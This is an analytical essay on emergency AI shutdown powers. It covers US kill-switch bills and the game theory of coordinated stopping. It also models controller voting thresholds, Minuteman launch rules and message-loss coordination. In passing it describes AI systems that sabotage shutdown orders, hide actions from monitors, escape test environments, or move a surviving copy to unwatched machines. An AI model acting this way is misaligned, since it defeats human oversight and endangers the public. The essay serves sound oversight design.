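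The secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Before giving the order, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be an incident in which a system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator never intended. It could also be unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

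After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and not responding would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

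The bill might not have applied to either of the summer's best-known cases. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. In Anthropic's case, outside researchers had got a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. That is misuse, while most of the bill's triggers concern a system acting against its developer's or operator's intentions. A single definition can't easily cover both kinds of incident without also covering a great deal of harmless behaviour. But the testing exclusion could reasonably end once a model escapes its test environment, since it is then hardly still being tested.

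The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario might earn too little for the bill to cover it. An order to the developer would achieve nothing, because the developer cannot reach the firm's agent. Perez recommends emergency authority to order interruption at the infrastructure level, which would let officials go to the data centre or cloud company instead. The July text of the bill also sets no conditions for restarting a system. A company could comply, fix the fault and still not know what evidence would persuade the secretary to lift the order.

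H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it has not passed by then, it must be reintroduced, though its prospects may improve in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic House.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but leave them to decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).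 He offered a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because it would cause further delay.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, is broader. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would not have to wait for an incident, but they would have to judge a danger that nobody has yet seen, and the June directive showed how open to dispute such judgments are.

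In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to be able to shut their models down. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order directing two state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require an independently tested kill switch, auditors inside AI laboratories, and reports on a wider range of incidents. The order does not itself require any company to install a switch, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) notes, and such a requirement would take a change in state law.

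### Should a government have this power?

A company and the public are not harmed equally by a missed or false stop. If a missed stop does 99 times as much harm as a false one, the public's threshold for stopping is the 1 percent probability of danger worked out earlier. A company that would bear all the harm from a false stop but only one eleventh of the harm from a missed one would prefer to wait until the probability was above 10 percent. Even a company that wasn't reckless could choose this, because most of the harm would fall on other people. This is the main argument for giving someone outside the company the power to overrule it.

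Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In its June statement, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but objected that the directive did not follow such a process. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power shortly before the order arrived and had asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

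His worry was plausible. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June directive. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills, though an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Because the government published neither a standard nor its evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was a punishment. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government now had a licensing regime in practice and that companies would be afraid to cross the White House. Kessler made a similar point more gently, telling Congress that the bureau had tools to use on companies that stayed out of the government's voluntary testing arrangements.

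Officials may also set the threshold for a shutdown too low, where a company might set it too high, because they may expect blame for a disaster but very little for the business that a false stop destroys. Paul's question about prescriptions is partly about the harm a false stop can do. The revenue and computing thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most medical software, but a hospital's software may still depend on a large model that the bill does cover. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to any mandatory switch. A switch that can disable a widely used model would indeed be an attractive target for criminals and hostile states. So are the controls that developers already use to withdraw their models, so it makes sense to protect those controls whether or not a law requires them.

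Much of the remaining disagreement is about review. H.R. 9917 keeps a model off while the company appeals, which is probably right for a real emergency, but it lets the secretary reject the appeal by doing nothing. A better rule would require a written decision within the five days, with reasons that a court could examine. Letting the order lapse if the secretary missed that deadline would protect companies more strongly, but it could put a dangerous system back into service. A second body with access to the secret evidence could review the order without that risk, though someone would have to choose its members before the emergency.

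### When stopping helps a rival

The June directive stopped one company while its competitors carried on. Companies expect the same to happen if they stop voluntarily, and this expectation can prevent a shutdown they would all prefer.

Suppose two companies learn that a training method they both use sometimes produces agents that hide their actions. Each has to decide whether to withdraw its best model until it has a fix, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the company making the choice, in arbitrary units.

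| | The rival stops | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The company stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **The company continues** | 3 | 2 |

If both companies stop, the danger passes and neither loses customers to the other. If only one stops, it loses customers and remains exposed to its rival's agents. The rival gains customers but still faces the danger from its own model.

If the rival stops with probability *q*, stopping is worth 4*q* on average and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Stopping is therefore better when 4*q* > *q* + 2, or when *q* is above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival has an even chance of stopping will continue, although both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

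If the extra customers are worth more, so that continuing alone is worth 5, the expected value of continuing is 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2. This is greater than 4*q* for every possible probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will stop gets 5 by continuing and only 4 by stopping.

In the stag hunt, the companies need good reason to believe each other, which inspectors or a shared deadline might provide. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to make continuing alone less attractive. A penalty of 2 on a company that continues alone would lower its payoff to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of such companies, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same average effect.

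More rivals make agreement harder. Suppose there are five, each stops independently with the same probability, and any one that continues spoils the result for everyone. If each is 95 percent likely to stop, the chance that all five do is about 77 percent, which is high enough to make stopping the better choice in the first game. If each is 90 percent likely to stop, the chance falls to about 59 percent, which is too low.

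Real companies meet repeatedly, talk to one another and care about their reputations, so these figures only illustrate the argument. They do show what a government with power over both companies could add. It could order them to stop at the same time and fine either one if it refused. H.R. 9917 would let the secretary fine a company for defying an order, but each order would follow from an incident at a particular company. If a shared training method had a fault, officials might need to stop companies that had not yet had an incident.

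The game also describes the pressure behind Anthropic's change of policy in February. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could end up less safe. In both games, a company that expects its rivals to continue should continue too, so observers cannot tell from its choice which game it is in.

### Stopping across borders

No government has authority over both American and Chinese developers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes a "symmetric international off-switch", in which the United States, Britain, China and others would build a means of rapidly deactivating AI systems everywhere. Symmetry is attractive because either everyone stops or nobody does. This removes the outcomes in which one side stops alone, so each country chooses only between the outcomes scored 4 and 2.

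It is hard to make a shutdown switch bind rival countries equally, because each would still control the data centres on its own territory and could ignore the signal or keep a few secret ones running. The 2023 proposal noted that a switch would need more monitoring of AI development and use. But the proposal was only a paragraph in a long survey, and it did not settle who could press the switch or how anyone would know that all the systems had stopped.

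The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, took up the idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It used "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work. Countries would build that capacity first and could then agree to a halt. This order makes sense in either game, because monitoring would give each country better evidence about what the others are doing, and controls on chips could make it harder to continue alone. Countries that disagree about the danger today might still agree to build the capacity to act later.

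Such a system would work better for halting training than for pursuing an escaped agent. Training a leading model occupies large data centres for a long time, so inspectors would have a chance to find it and governments would have time to consult. An escaped agent running on a few machines could finish its work before governments had met, so countries would have to agree in advance on what each could do in that kind of emergency without asking the others.

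Companies have begun to discuss a more modest arrangement. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers called for an international capacity to control the pace of the most advanced AI development. On 12 September Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies and coordinating checkpoints based on what models can do. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators.

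In either version of the game, a company does better when its rival stops, whether or not it stops itself. A company therefore has reason to endorse a general slowdown even if it would not stop alone, so four endorsements are weak evidence that anyone would. Admitting evaluators demands more of a company and is better evidence. If those evaluators could tell other companies what they had found, each company would have a firmer basis for estimating *q*. That could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would also need a penalty. The US government could impose one on American firms, but President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation two days later. The proposal concerns the pace of development, and Perez observes that it leaves open how anyone would stop a system that is already running.

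People have coordinated across borders against dangerous software before, without a treaty or a common authority. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Every day, the infected machines all generated the same new list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those names to take control. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that run the domain-name system formed a working group, calculated the names in advance and registered or blocked them first.

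In March 2009 a new version appeared that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from the start of April, spread over more than a hundred national and other top-level domains. The group had less than a month to reach the organisations that ran those domains, many of which had never worked with it. Most cooperated, and the group kept the creators from using the names to control infected computers. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and in April its creators used this route to distribute spam software and fake antivirus programs. Millions of machines remained infected because the group could not clean other people's computers.

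Cooperation was easier for the group than it would be for rival AI developers. Its members lost almost nothing by blocking a few hundred names and gained no customers by leaving them open, so they needed only a list, a deadline and someone to call. The organisations that an escaped agent depends on or attacks, such as cloud companies and banks, often have little to gain from serving it either. They could join a voluntary coalition to revoke its credentials and refuse its requests. The agent's developer may have much more to lose, especially if stopping the agent means withdrawing a profitable model while competitors keep theirs available.

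## How many controllers should have to agree?

H.R. 9917 would create a one-person rule by giving one official the final say on a shutdown. At the other extreme, a unanimous rule would require every controller to agree. A *k*-of-*n* rule falls between the two and lets any *k* of *n* controllers give a valid stop order. For example, a three-of-seven rule requires any three of the seven controllers to agree. Lowering *k* makes missed stops rarer and false stops more common.

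### Seven controllers

Suppose seven controllers receive the same alarm, and each decides independently whether to vote for a stop. If the danger is real, each votes to stop with probability 0.8. If the alarm is false, each does so with probability 0.1. Let *v* be whichever of these probabilities applies. The chance of at least *k* votes from *n* controllers is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *v*ʲ (1 − *v*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

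where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. There are 35 ways to pick three controllers out of seven, so the chance of exactly three votes in a real emergency is 35 × 0.8³ × 0.2⁴, or about 2.9 percent. In those cases a three-vote rule stops the system and a four-vote rule does not.

| Votes needed | Real dangers missed | False alarms that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 52% |
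| 2 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 79% | 0.00001% |

Each of these controllers recognises a real danger four times out of five, but if all of them must agree to a shutdown, the group misses about four out of five real dangers. If one controller is enough, the group shuts the system down for half of all false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often alarms are real. If 1 percent of alarms are real, a false stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed stop does 1,000, then the expected harm per alarm is 0.15 with two votes, 0.07 with three and 0.34 with four, so three is best. Four votes is best if a missed stop does only 10 times as much harm as a false one, and two is best if it does 10,000 times as much. Three is best for any ratio between about 80 and 2,900, so controllers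 don't need precise estimates of harm to choose a threshold.

The votes are evidence about the danger. A controller is eight times as likely to vote for a stop in a real emergency as in a false alarm, so each vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Each refusal multiplies them by two ninths. Three votes for stopping and four against nearly cancel out, raising the probability of danger only from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. That is above the 1 percent threshold in the earlier example, so controllers facing the same stakes would be right to stop a system that most of them consider safe.

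Fewer votes should be enough when a larger share of the alarms is real. About one in eleven alarms from the monitor described earlier was real. At that rate, three votes would be better than four even if a missed stop did only 10 times as much harm as a false one. Requiring unanimity is very hard to justify, because even with only 1 percent of alarms real, it would be the best rule only if a false stop did nearly 600 times as much harm as a missed one.

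### Larger groups and longer chains

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) used the same formula in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* to study how companies choose projects. They found that the best threshold rises as a committee grows, but by less than one vote for each new member. If a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, doubling the group from seven to 14 raises the best threshold from three to six. Missed stops then fall from 0.5 to 0.04 percent, and false stops from 2.6 to 0.15 percent.

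Larger groups are also slower. If each of seven controllers takes five minutes to explain a judgement, they need 35 minutes on a shared call, or three and a half hours of conversation if they can only talk in pairs. Fourteen controllers would need 70 minutes or about 15 hours. A group in a hurry could vote first and explain afterwards.

Many organisations make decisions without a vote. An engineer who sees a problem may have to persuade a manager, who then has to persuade an executive. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual errors combine. They compared hierarchies, where a proposal needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one member can approve it.

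With the same probabilities as before, a three-level hierarchy would miss 49 percent of real dangers and stop for 0.1 percent of false alarms. If any of the three people could order the stop, they would miss 0.8 percent and stop for 27 percent. These error rates match those of a unanimous rule and a one-person rule for three people, but a hierarchy also takes longer. The engineer dismisses most false alarms immediately, while a real danger must pass three reviews before anyone stops the system.

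A group that votes can still face this problem when it tries to carry out its decision. If three companies must each shut something down, and each does so 95 percent of the time, 14 percent of valid orders will fail, which is four times the share of real dangers that the four-vote rule misses.

### When controllers fail together

These figures assume that controllers make mistakes independently. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a common-cause failure, such as a network outage or a set of forged logs, that keeps all seven from voting to stop. The four-vote rule then misses 8.2 percent of real dangers instead of 3.3 percent. Requiring fewer votes helps only a little, because even a one-person rule misses 5 percent. Adding a hundred more controllers who depend on the same network and logs would not reduce the figure below 5 percent either.

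A common cause can also produce false stops. If 1 percent of false alarms come with evidence that fools every controller, even a rule requiring unanimity will stop the system for at least 1 percent of false alarms. If the controllers' errors were independent, it would do so for one in ten million.

Adding a second group would help much more than adding members to the first, provided the second had its own evidence and means of communication. Suppose there are two groups of seven, either of which can stop the system with four votes, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being silenced. Together they would miss about 0.7 percent of real dangers and stop the system for 0.5 percent of false alarms.

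A committee reviewed the safety of Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile, before the first ones entered service. The resulting *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (U.S. Air Force, 1961) warned against assuming that people who work in similar environments act independently. It had no systematic data, but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in bursts. It recommended a simple barrier to keep the two officers in a launch crew from seeing each other during a launch. AI controllers could similarly vote before seeing anyone else's vote.

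The committee also distrusted very small probabilities. It thought the chance that engineers had overlooked the worst way the equipment could fail was much higher than the official figures implied. The smallest numbers in the table are suspect for the same reason.

Absent controllers can do as much damage as mistaken ones. If two of the seven are unreachable and the rule still requires four votes, the group misses 26 percent of real dangers. Lowering the threshold to three for the remaining five would cut that to 6 percent. But if the threshold dropped automatically, an attacker could cut off some controllers so that fewer votes were needed. Naming deputies in advance is safer because it keeps the group at full size.

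### How Minuteman crews vote

The Air Force uses a *k*-of-*n* rule to launch Minuteman missiles. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that five crews of two officers share each squadron of 50 missiles, and that two crews have to vote for a launch. Both members of a crew must turn their keys at the same time. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch centre where the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. An airborne command post could also cast the second vote.

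Much like a rule for stopping AI, this rule has to prevent two opposite errors. The Air Force must not launch without the president's order, and it must be able to launch when the president gives one. One crew cannot launch alone, and several launch centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. The squadron can still cast two votes after losing three of its five crews.

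Whether a launch goes ahead depends partly on which officers refuse. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers in four different crews could prevent a launch by refusing, unless the airborne post supplied the second vote.

Voting in pairs makes sense for a missile force, where the two officers in each crew watch each other and any two surviving crews can act, but it would suit AI controllers less well. With the earlier probabilities, ten controllers voting in five pairs would miss 6 percent of real dangers and stop the system for 0.1 percent of false alarms. If any five of the ten could stop it, they would miss 0.6 percent of real dangers and stop it for 0.2 percent of false alarms.

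Minuteman officers also have a different job from AI controllers. The president alone decides whether to launch, and the officers check that the order is genuine and carry it out. AI controllers would have to judge the danger themselves, so they are more likely to disagree in good faith. Shutting down an AI system is also easier to undo, because people can usually restart it, while nobody can recall a missile after launch. It therefore makes sense to let a single controller stop an AI system briefly, even though a single officer shouldn't be able to launch a missile.

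Even this carefully designed system has had common-cause failures. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) recounts how a launch centre in Wyoming began transmitting out of turn on 23 October 2010, and the squadron's normal communications with its 50 missiles broke down for about 45 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the fault affected all five centres and resembled faults at two other bases in the late 1990s. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles, and it had the airborne post as a backup. But one faulty centre disrupted the other four, although an officer quoted by Wiese says the system has no single points of failure.

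The people may not follow the rules either. In 1961 the military assured the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that its nuclear forces were safe. He sent an assistant to visit the sites. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) reports that the assistant found widespread violations of the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that Minuteman crews broke the same rule by sleeping on duty. In 1977 the Air Force removed the unlock code from the launch centres so that one officer could safely sleep while the other kept watch. Blair says the code had been eight zeros until then, which the Air Force denies. The people who control an AI system's shutdown could hold an unannounced vote at three in the morning to find out how many of them are available.

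### The most alarmed controller

If any controller can stop a system alone, the most alarmed one decides for everybody whether it keeps running. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, in which several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value correctly on average, but with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

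Suppose the action is harmful, and the typical error in estimating its value is as large as the harm. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty, even though nobody in this model is selfish or unusually reckless. The group goes wrong because the highest estimate determines whether the action happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The 52 percent in the first row of the table has the same cause.

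Unanimity has the opposite problem. Any controller can prevent a shutdown by withholding a vote, so the least alarmed controller decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

The unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against letting one person stop a system alone when a false stop does lasting harm and many people with that power are judging the same evidence. The argument is weaker when they can quickly undo a stop, though Bostrom and colleagues note that even reversible actions waste resources and can start a tug-of-war. If a missed stop is bad enough, a bias towards stopping is desirable. With seven controllers and 1 percent of alarms real, a one-person rule becomes the best choice when a missed stop is about 100,000 times as bad as a false one.

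In the model, disagreement also comes only from error, but a lone dissenter may know something the others don't. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. An engineer who has seen evidence that an AI system is dangerous should show it to the other controllers if there is time, and be able to pause the system if there isn't.

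People who know about the curse can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that whether the curse affects people depends on how they reason. But to compensate correctly, a controller must know how many others have the same power and trust them to make the same adjustment. That is difficult in an emergency, so it is easier to build the caution into the voting rule.

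Bostrom and colleagues consider letting one designated person decide, such as the tallest. Here, that could be the controller on duty. This removes the bias towards stopping but leaves the group with one person's errors. In the earlier example, that person misses 20 percent of real dangers and stops for 10 percent of false alarms. A majority vote does better because it follows the middle estimate rather than the extremes. All of this assumes that people act on their judgement. The riders at Davis station mostly did not, and such hesitation could offset some of the curse.

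### Pausing and restarting

Critch and Krueger worry that controllers might halt a shared system so often that it would no longer be worth sharing, which is realistic at these error rates. With 100 alarms a year, 99 of them false, seven controllers who could each stop the system alone would wrongly halt it about once a week. Requiring three votes would reduce this to two or three times a year, and requiring four would reduce it to about once every four years.

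Controllers could keep most of the speed of a one-person rule by limiting how long one person can stop the system. For example, any controller could pause it for an hour, after which it would resume unless three of the seven voted to keep it off. They would still pause it wrongly about once a week, but each mistaken pause would usually last only an hour. Where even an hour's pause would do serious harm, as with a power grid, the pause could cover only the most dangerous actions.

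The hour also gives the other controllers time to investigate. Suppose the extra evidence raises each controller's chance of recognising a real danger from 0.8 to 0.9, and lowers their chance of being fooled by a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.05. A four-vote rule would then miss 0.3 percent of real dangers instead of 3.3 percent, and only 0.02 percent of false alarms would lead to a longer stop.

The 1961 Minuteman review dealt with a similar problem. In the design it examined, a crew could answer another crew's launch vote with an order to inhibit the launch, but the missiles then stayed ready to fire on one more vote. The U.S. Air Force committee wanted the system to reset itself after a short delay, without letting any one officer block a launch permanently. In one alternative design, a lone launch vote expired after five minutes.

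Votes to stop an AI system should expire too. If votes accumulated over ten false alarms, there would be about an 80 percent chance that at least four of the seven controllers had voted to stop at some point, which would halt the system under a four-vote rule. If votes expired after each alarm, the chance of a false stop over the ten alarms would be less than 3 percent.

Restarting needs its own threshold. Suppose there are seven controllers, and three votes can stop the system while four can restart it. If three controllers think it is dangerous and four think it is safe, each side can keep reversing the other. To prevent this, the votes needed to stop and the votes needed to restart must add up to more than the number of controllers, so if three votes can stop the system, restarting it must take at least five. Under the same rule, if one controller could stop the system, restarting it would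 take all seven votes, which would give every controller a permanent veto. One-person stops must therefore expire, and the controller who called one should not be able to renew it alone.

The group also has to decide what happens if nobody votes during a pause. If the system resumes automatically, an event that prevents the controllers from voting could put a dangerous system back into service. If it stays off until five people vote to restart it, the same event could turn a mistaken pause into a long outage. A system that could do catastrophic harm should probably stay off, while a hospital's scheduling software should probably resume. If the controllers lose contact before anyone can call a pause, only default-off authorisation would stop the system.

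Critch and Krueger also worry about abuse. They suggest that two AI institutes that fear each other's risk-taking might give each other some control over how their technology is used. But a company may gain customers by pausing a rival's model over a false alarm, whereas the model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants what is best for the group. One safeguard would be to make a company that pauses a rival's model pause its own comparable model for the same time, so that it has much less to gain from a false alarm.

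A criminal who steals a controller's credentials calls for a different remedy. Under a one-person rule, the thief could keep the system off. If each controller can call only one short pause per alarm, the thief can cause much less disruption before the other controllers notice. They can then revoke the stolen access, as Critch and Krueger recommend.

People who want a system to keep running could use revocation to remove controllers who want to stop it. Removing two of seven controllers while still requiring three votes would raise the share of missed dangers from 0.5 to 6 percent. A separate body could handle revocations and appoint replacements immediately. If a suspected controller has already called a pause, the pause should last its full term while the other controllers examine the evidence, since even a controller with bad motives may be right about the danger.

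## How can controllers act together when messages may be lost, watched or forged?

Every voting rule depends on votes and orders reaching the right people, coming from whoever appears to have sent them, and staying hidden from the AI system. In an emergency, the network may drop messages, an intruder may forge them, and the system may have access to the controllers' email. Computer scientists have studied lost and false messages since the 1970s, and some of their best-known results are proofs that agreement is impossible under specific conditions. Controllers can often arrange their work so that those conditions don't apply.

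### Lost messages

Suppose two copies of a dangerous agent are running, one in Ana's data centre and one in Ben's. If Ana and Ben stop both copies at the same moment, the agent is gone. If only one of them acts, the remaining copy notices and moves to machines that nobody is watching. Neither controller wants to act without being sure that the other will too, but they have to coordinate over a network that sometimes drops messages.

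Ana writes to Ben that they should both stop at noon. The message arrives, but Ana doesn't know that, so she can't rely on him yet. Ben sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But Ben doesn't know whether Ana has received it, and he knows that she won't act unless she has. Ana can acknowledge his acknowledgement, but then she won't know whether he has received hers.

Jim Gray formalised this as the coordinated attack problem in 1978, with two generals who must attack together and a messenger whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of acknowledgements is enough, even if every message happens to arrive. If some procedure did work, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages it ever needed, say ten. The general who sent the tenth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.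 Since the two always act together, the other general must also attack whether or not it arrives. Nine messages would therefore have been enough, which contradicts ten being the fewest. The fewest can't be zero either, because then the other general would never have heard of the plan.

Ana and Ben lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels, so a finite exchange cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that where messages can fail, exchanging them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them.

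Some facts become common knowledge without any messages. At five o'clock, for example, everyone who can see a shared clock has common knowledge that it is five. If Ana and Ben meet on Monday and agree to stop their copies of the agent at noon on Friday, they need no further messages. They could also agree to stop at noon every day unless a duty officer sends both of them permission to continue, which is called default-off authorisation. In an emergency the officer sends nothing, and both copies stop. The permission may still reach Ana but not Ben, so that only Ben's copy stops, but this can happen only on days when the officer thinks the agent is safe. If the danger appears just after noon, however, the agent runs for almost another day, so each permission should cover a shorter period.

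Meeting in person can also create common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show why. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Neither can at first, but when he asks again both can, because each realises that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have said yes the first time. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked this out. A duty officer who phones seven controllers one by one can leave them in a similar position, because each knows about the danger but not what the others have heard. Telling them all together in one room is better, or on one call if they can't meet.

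### When is almost certain good enough?

Ana and Ben might settle for being nearly sure of each other. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long chain of confirmations can leave people in a very different position than common knowledge would. In a shutdown version of his game, stopping both copies is worth 10, stopping only one is worth −15, and leaving both running is worth 0. When Ana's monitor detects a danger, her computer alerts Ben's, and the two computers automatically exchange confirmations until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost.

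Suppose Ana's computer has sent the alert and received no reply. Either the alert got lost, which happens 10 percent of the time, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which happens 9 percent of the time. The chance that Ben did not get the alert is therefore about 53 percent, and in that case he will leave his copy running, as on any normal day. Stopping her own copy is worth at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 15 to Ana, or about −3, so she leaves it running too.

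Suppose Ben received the alert and replied, but heard nothing more. He faces the same odds that his reply was lost, and he knows that Ana will not stop if it was, so he doesn't stop either. The same reasoning applies after every further message, so even after fifty confirmations, two perfectly rational controllers would leave the agent running, although both know it is dangerous.

The result depends on how harmful it is to stop alone. If that harm were 5, Ana would gain about 2 by stopping without waiting for a reply, provided Ben stops whenever he receives an alert. At this rate of message loss, they can coordinate a stop once the benefit of stopping together is more than about 1.1 times the harm of stopping alone. Reducing that harm therefore helps more than adding another confirmation.

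Many partial stops are harmless. When the clinics' purchasing agent malfunctioned, the bank could have held the payments without waiting for the model's provider, and nobody would have been worse off. In cases like this, each controller can stop whatever they control and tell the others afterwards. Exact timing matters mainly when the system might react to the first stop, or when one part is dangerous to run without another. Halpern and Moses show that practical systems can't guarantee perfectly simultaneous action, but can often achieve weaker goals, such as having everyone act within a fixed time of each other.

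Real people are also less cautious than Rubinstein's players. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 people play a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart. They should meet in the canteen if both arrive before nine, and go to their offices otherwise. Each knows only their own arrival time. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then also go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go there. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the office is always the only safe choice.

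The penalty for ending up in different places was up to 921 times the penalty for meeting in the canteen. Participants still tried to meet, even when they had very little shared knowledge. This suggests that controllers who have exchanged one or two confirmations are more likely to go ahead than to freeze. That is good when a partial stop is harmless, but otherwise they need a rule agreed and practised beforehand, because they may wrongly believe they have an understanding.

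### Accidents and attackers

If messages get lost at random, repeating them solves the problem for most purposes. When each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost, ten copies all fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) studies how well two parties can agree under such losses. With ten rounds of messages and a 10 percent loss rate, the lowest possible chance of disagreement is also one in ten billion. The parties achieve this if each one acts whenever it knows of any alarm.

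Larger groups can also coordinate reliably. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a two-round procedure that would leave seven controllers in disagreement about once in ten million runs, using at most seven broadcasts. It assumes that each broadcast reaches either everyone else or nobody, so it suits a shared radio channel better than separate emails.

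As with votes, these tiny probabilities don't hold when the copies can fail from a common cause. If there is a 1 percent chance that the whole network is down, all ten copies fail about once in a hundred times. Splitting them between two networks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an outage, reduces this to about once in ten thousand.

An attacker who chooses which messages to block is much harder to beat. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr, Rajsbaum and a co-author, 2026) considers a group that must not act if any member objects, and must act if everyone agrees and every message arrives. It proves that with *R* rounds of messages, an attacker can always create at least a 1/*R* chance that some members act and others don't. With ten rounds, the chance of a split is at least 10 percent, and reducing it to one in ten billion would take at least ten billion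 rounds. This is because a member's chance of acting has to rise from zero when no messages arrive to one when all do. An attacker can move between these extremes in *R* steps, and no step can change the member's chance of acting by more than the chance of a split.

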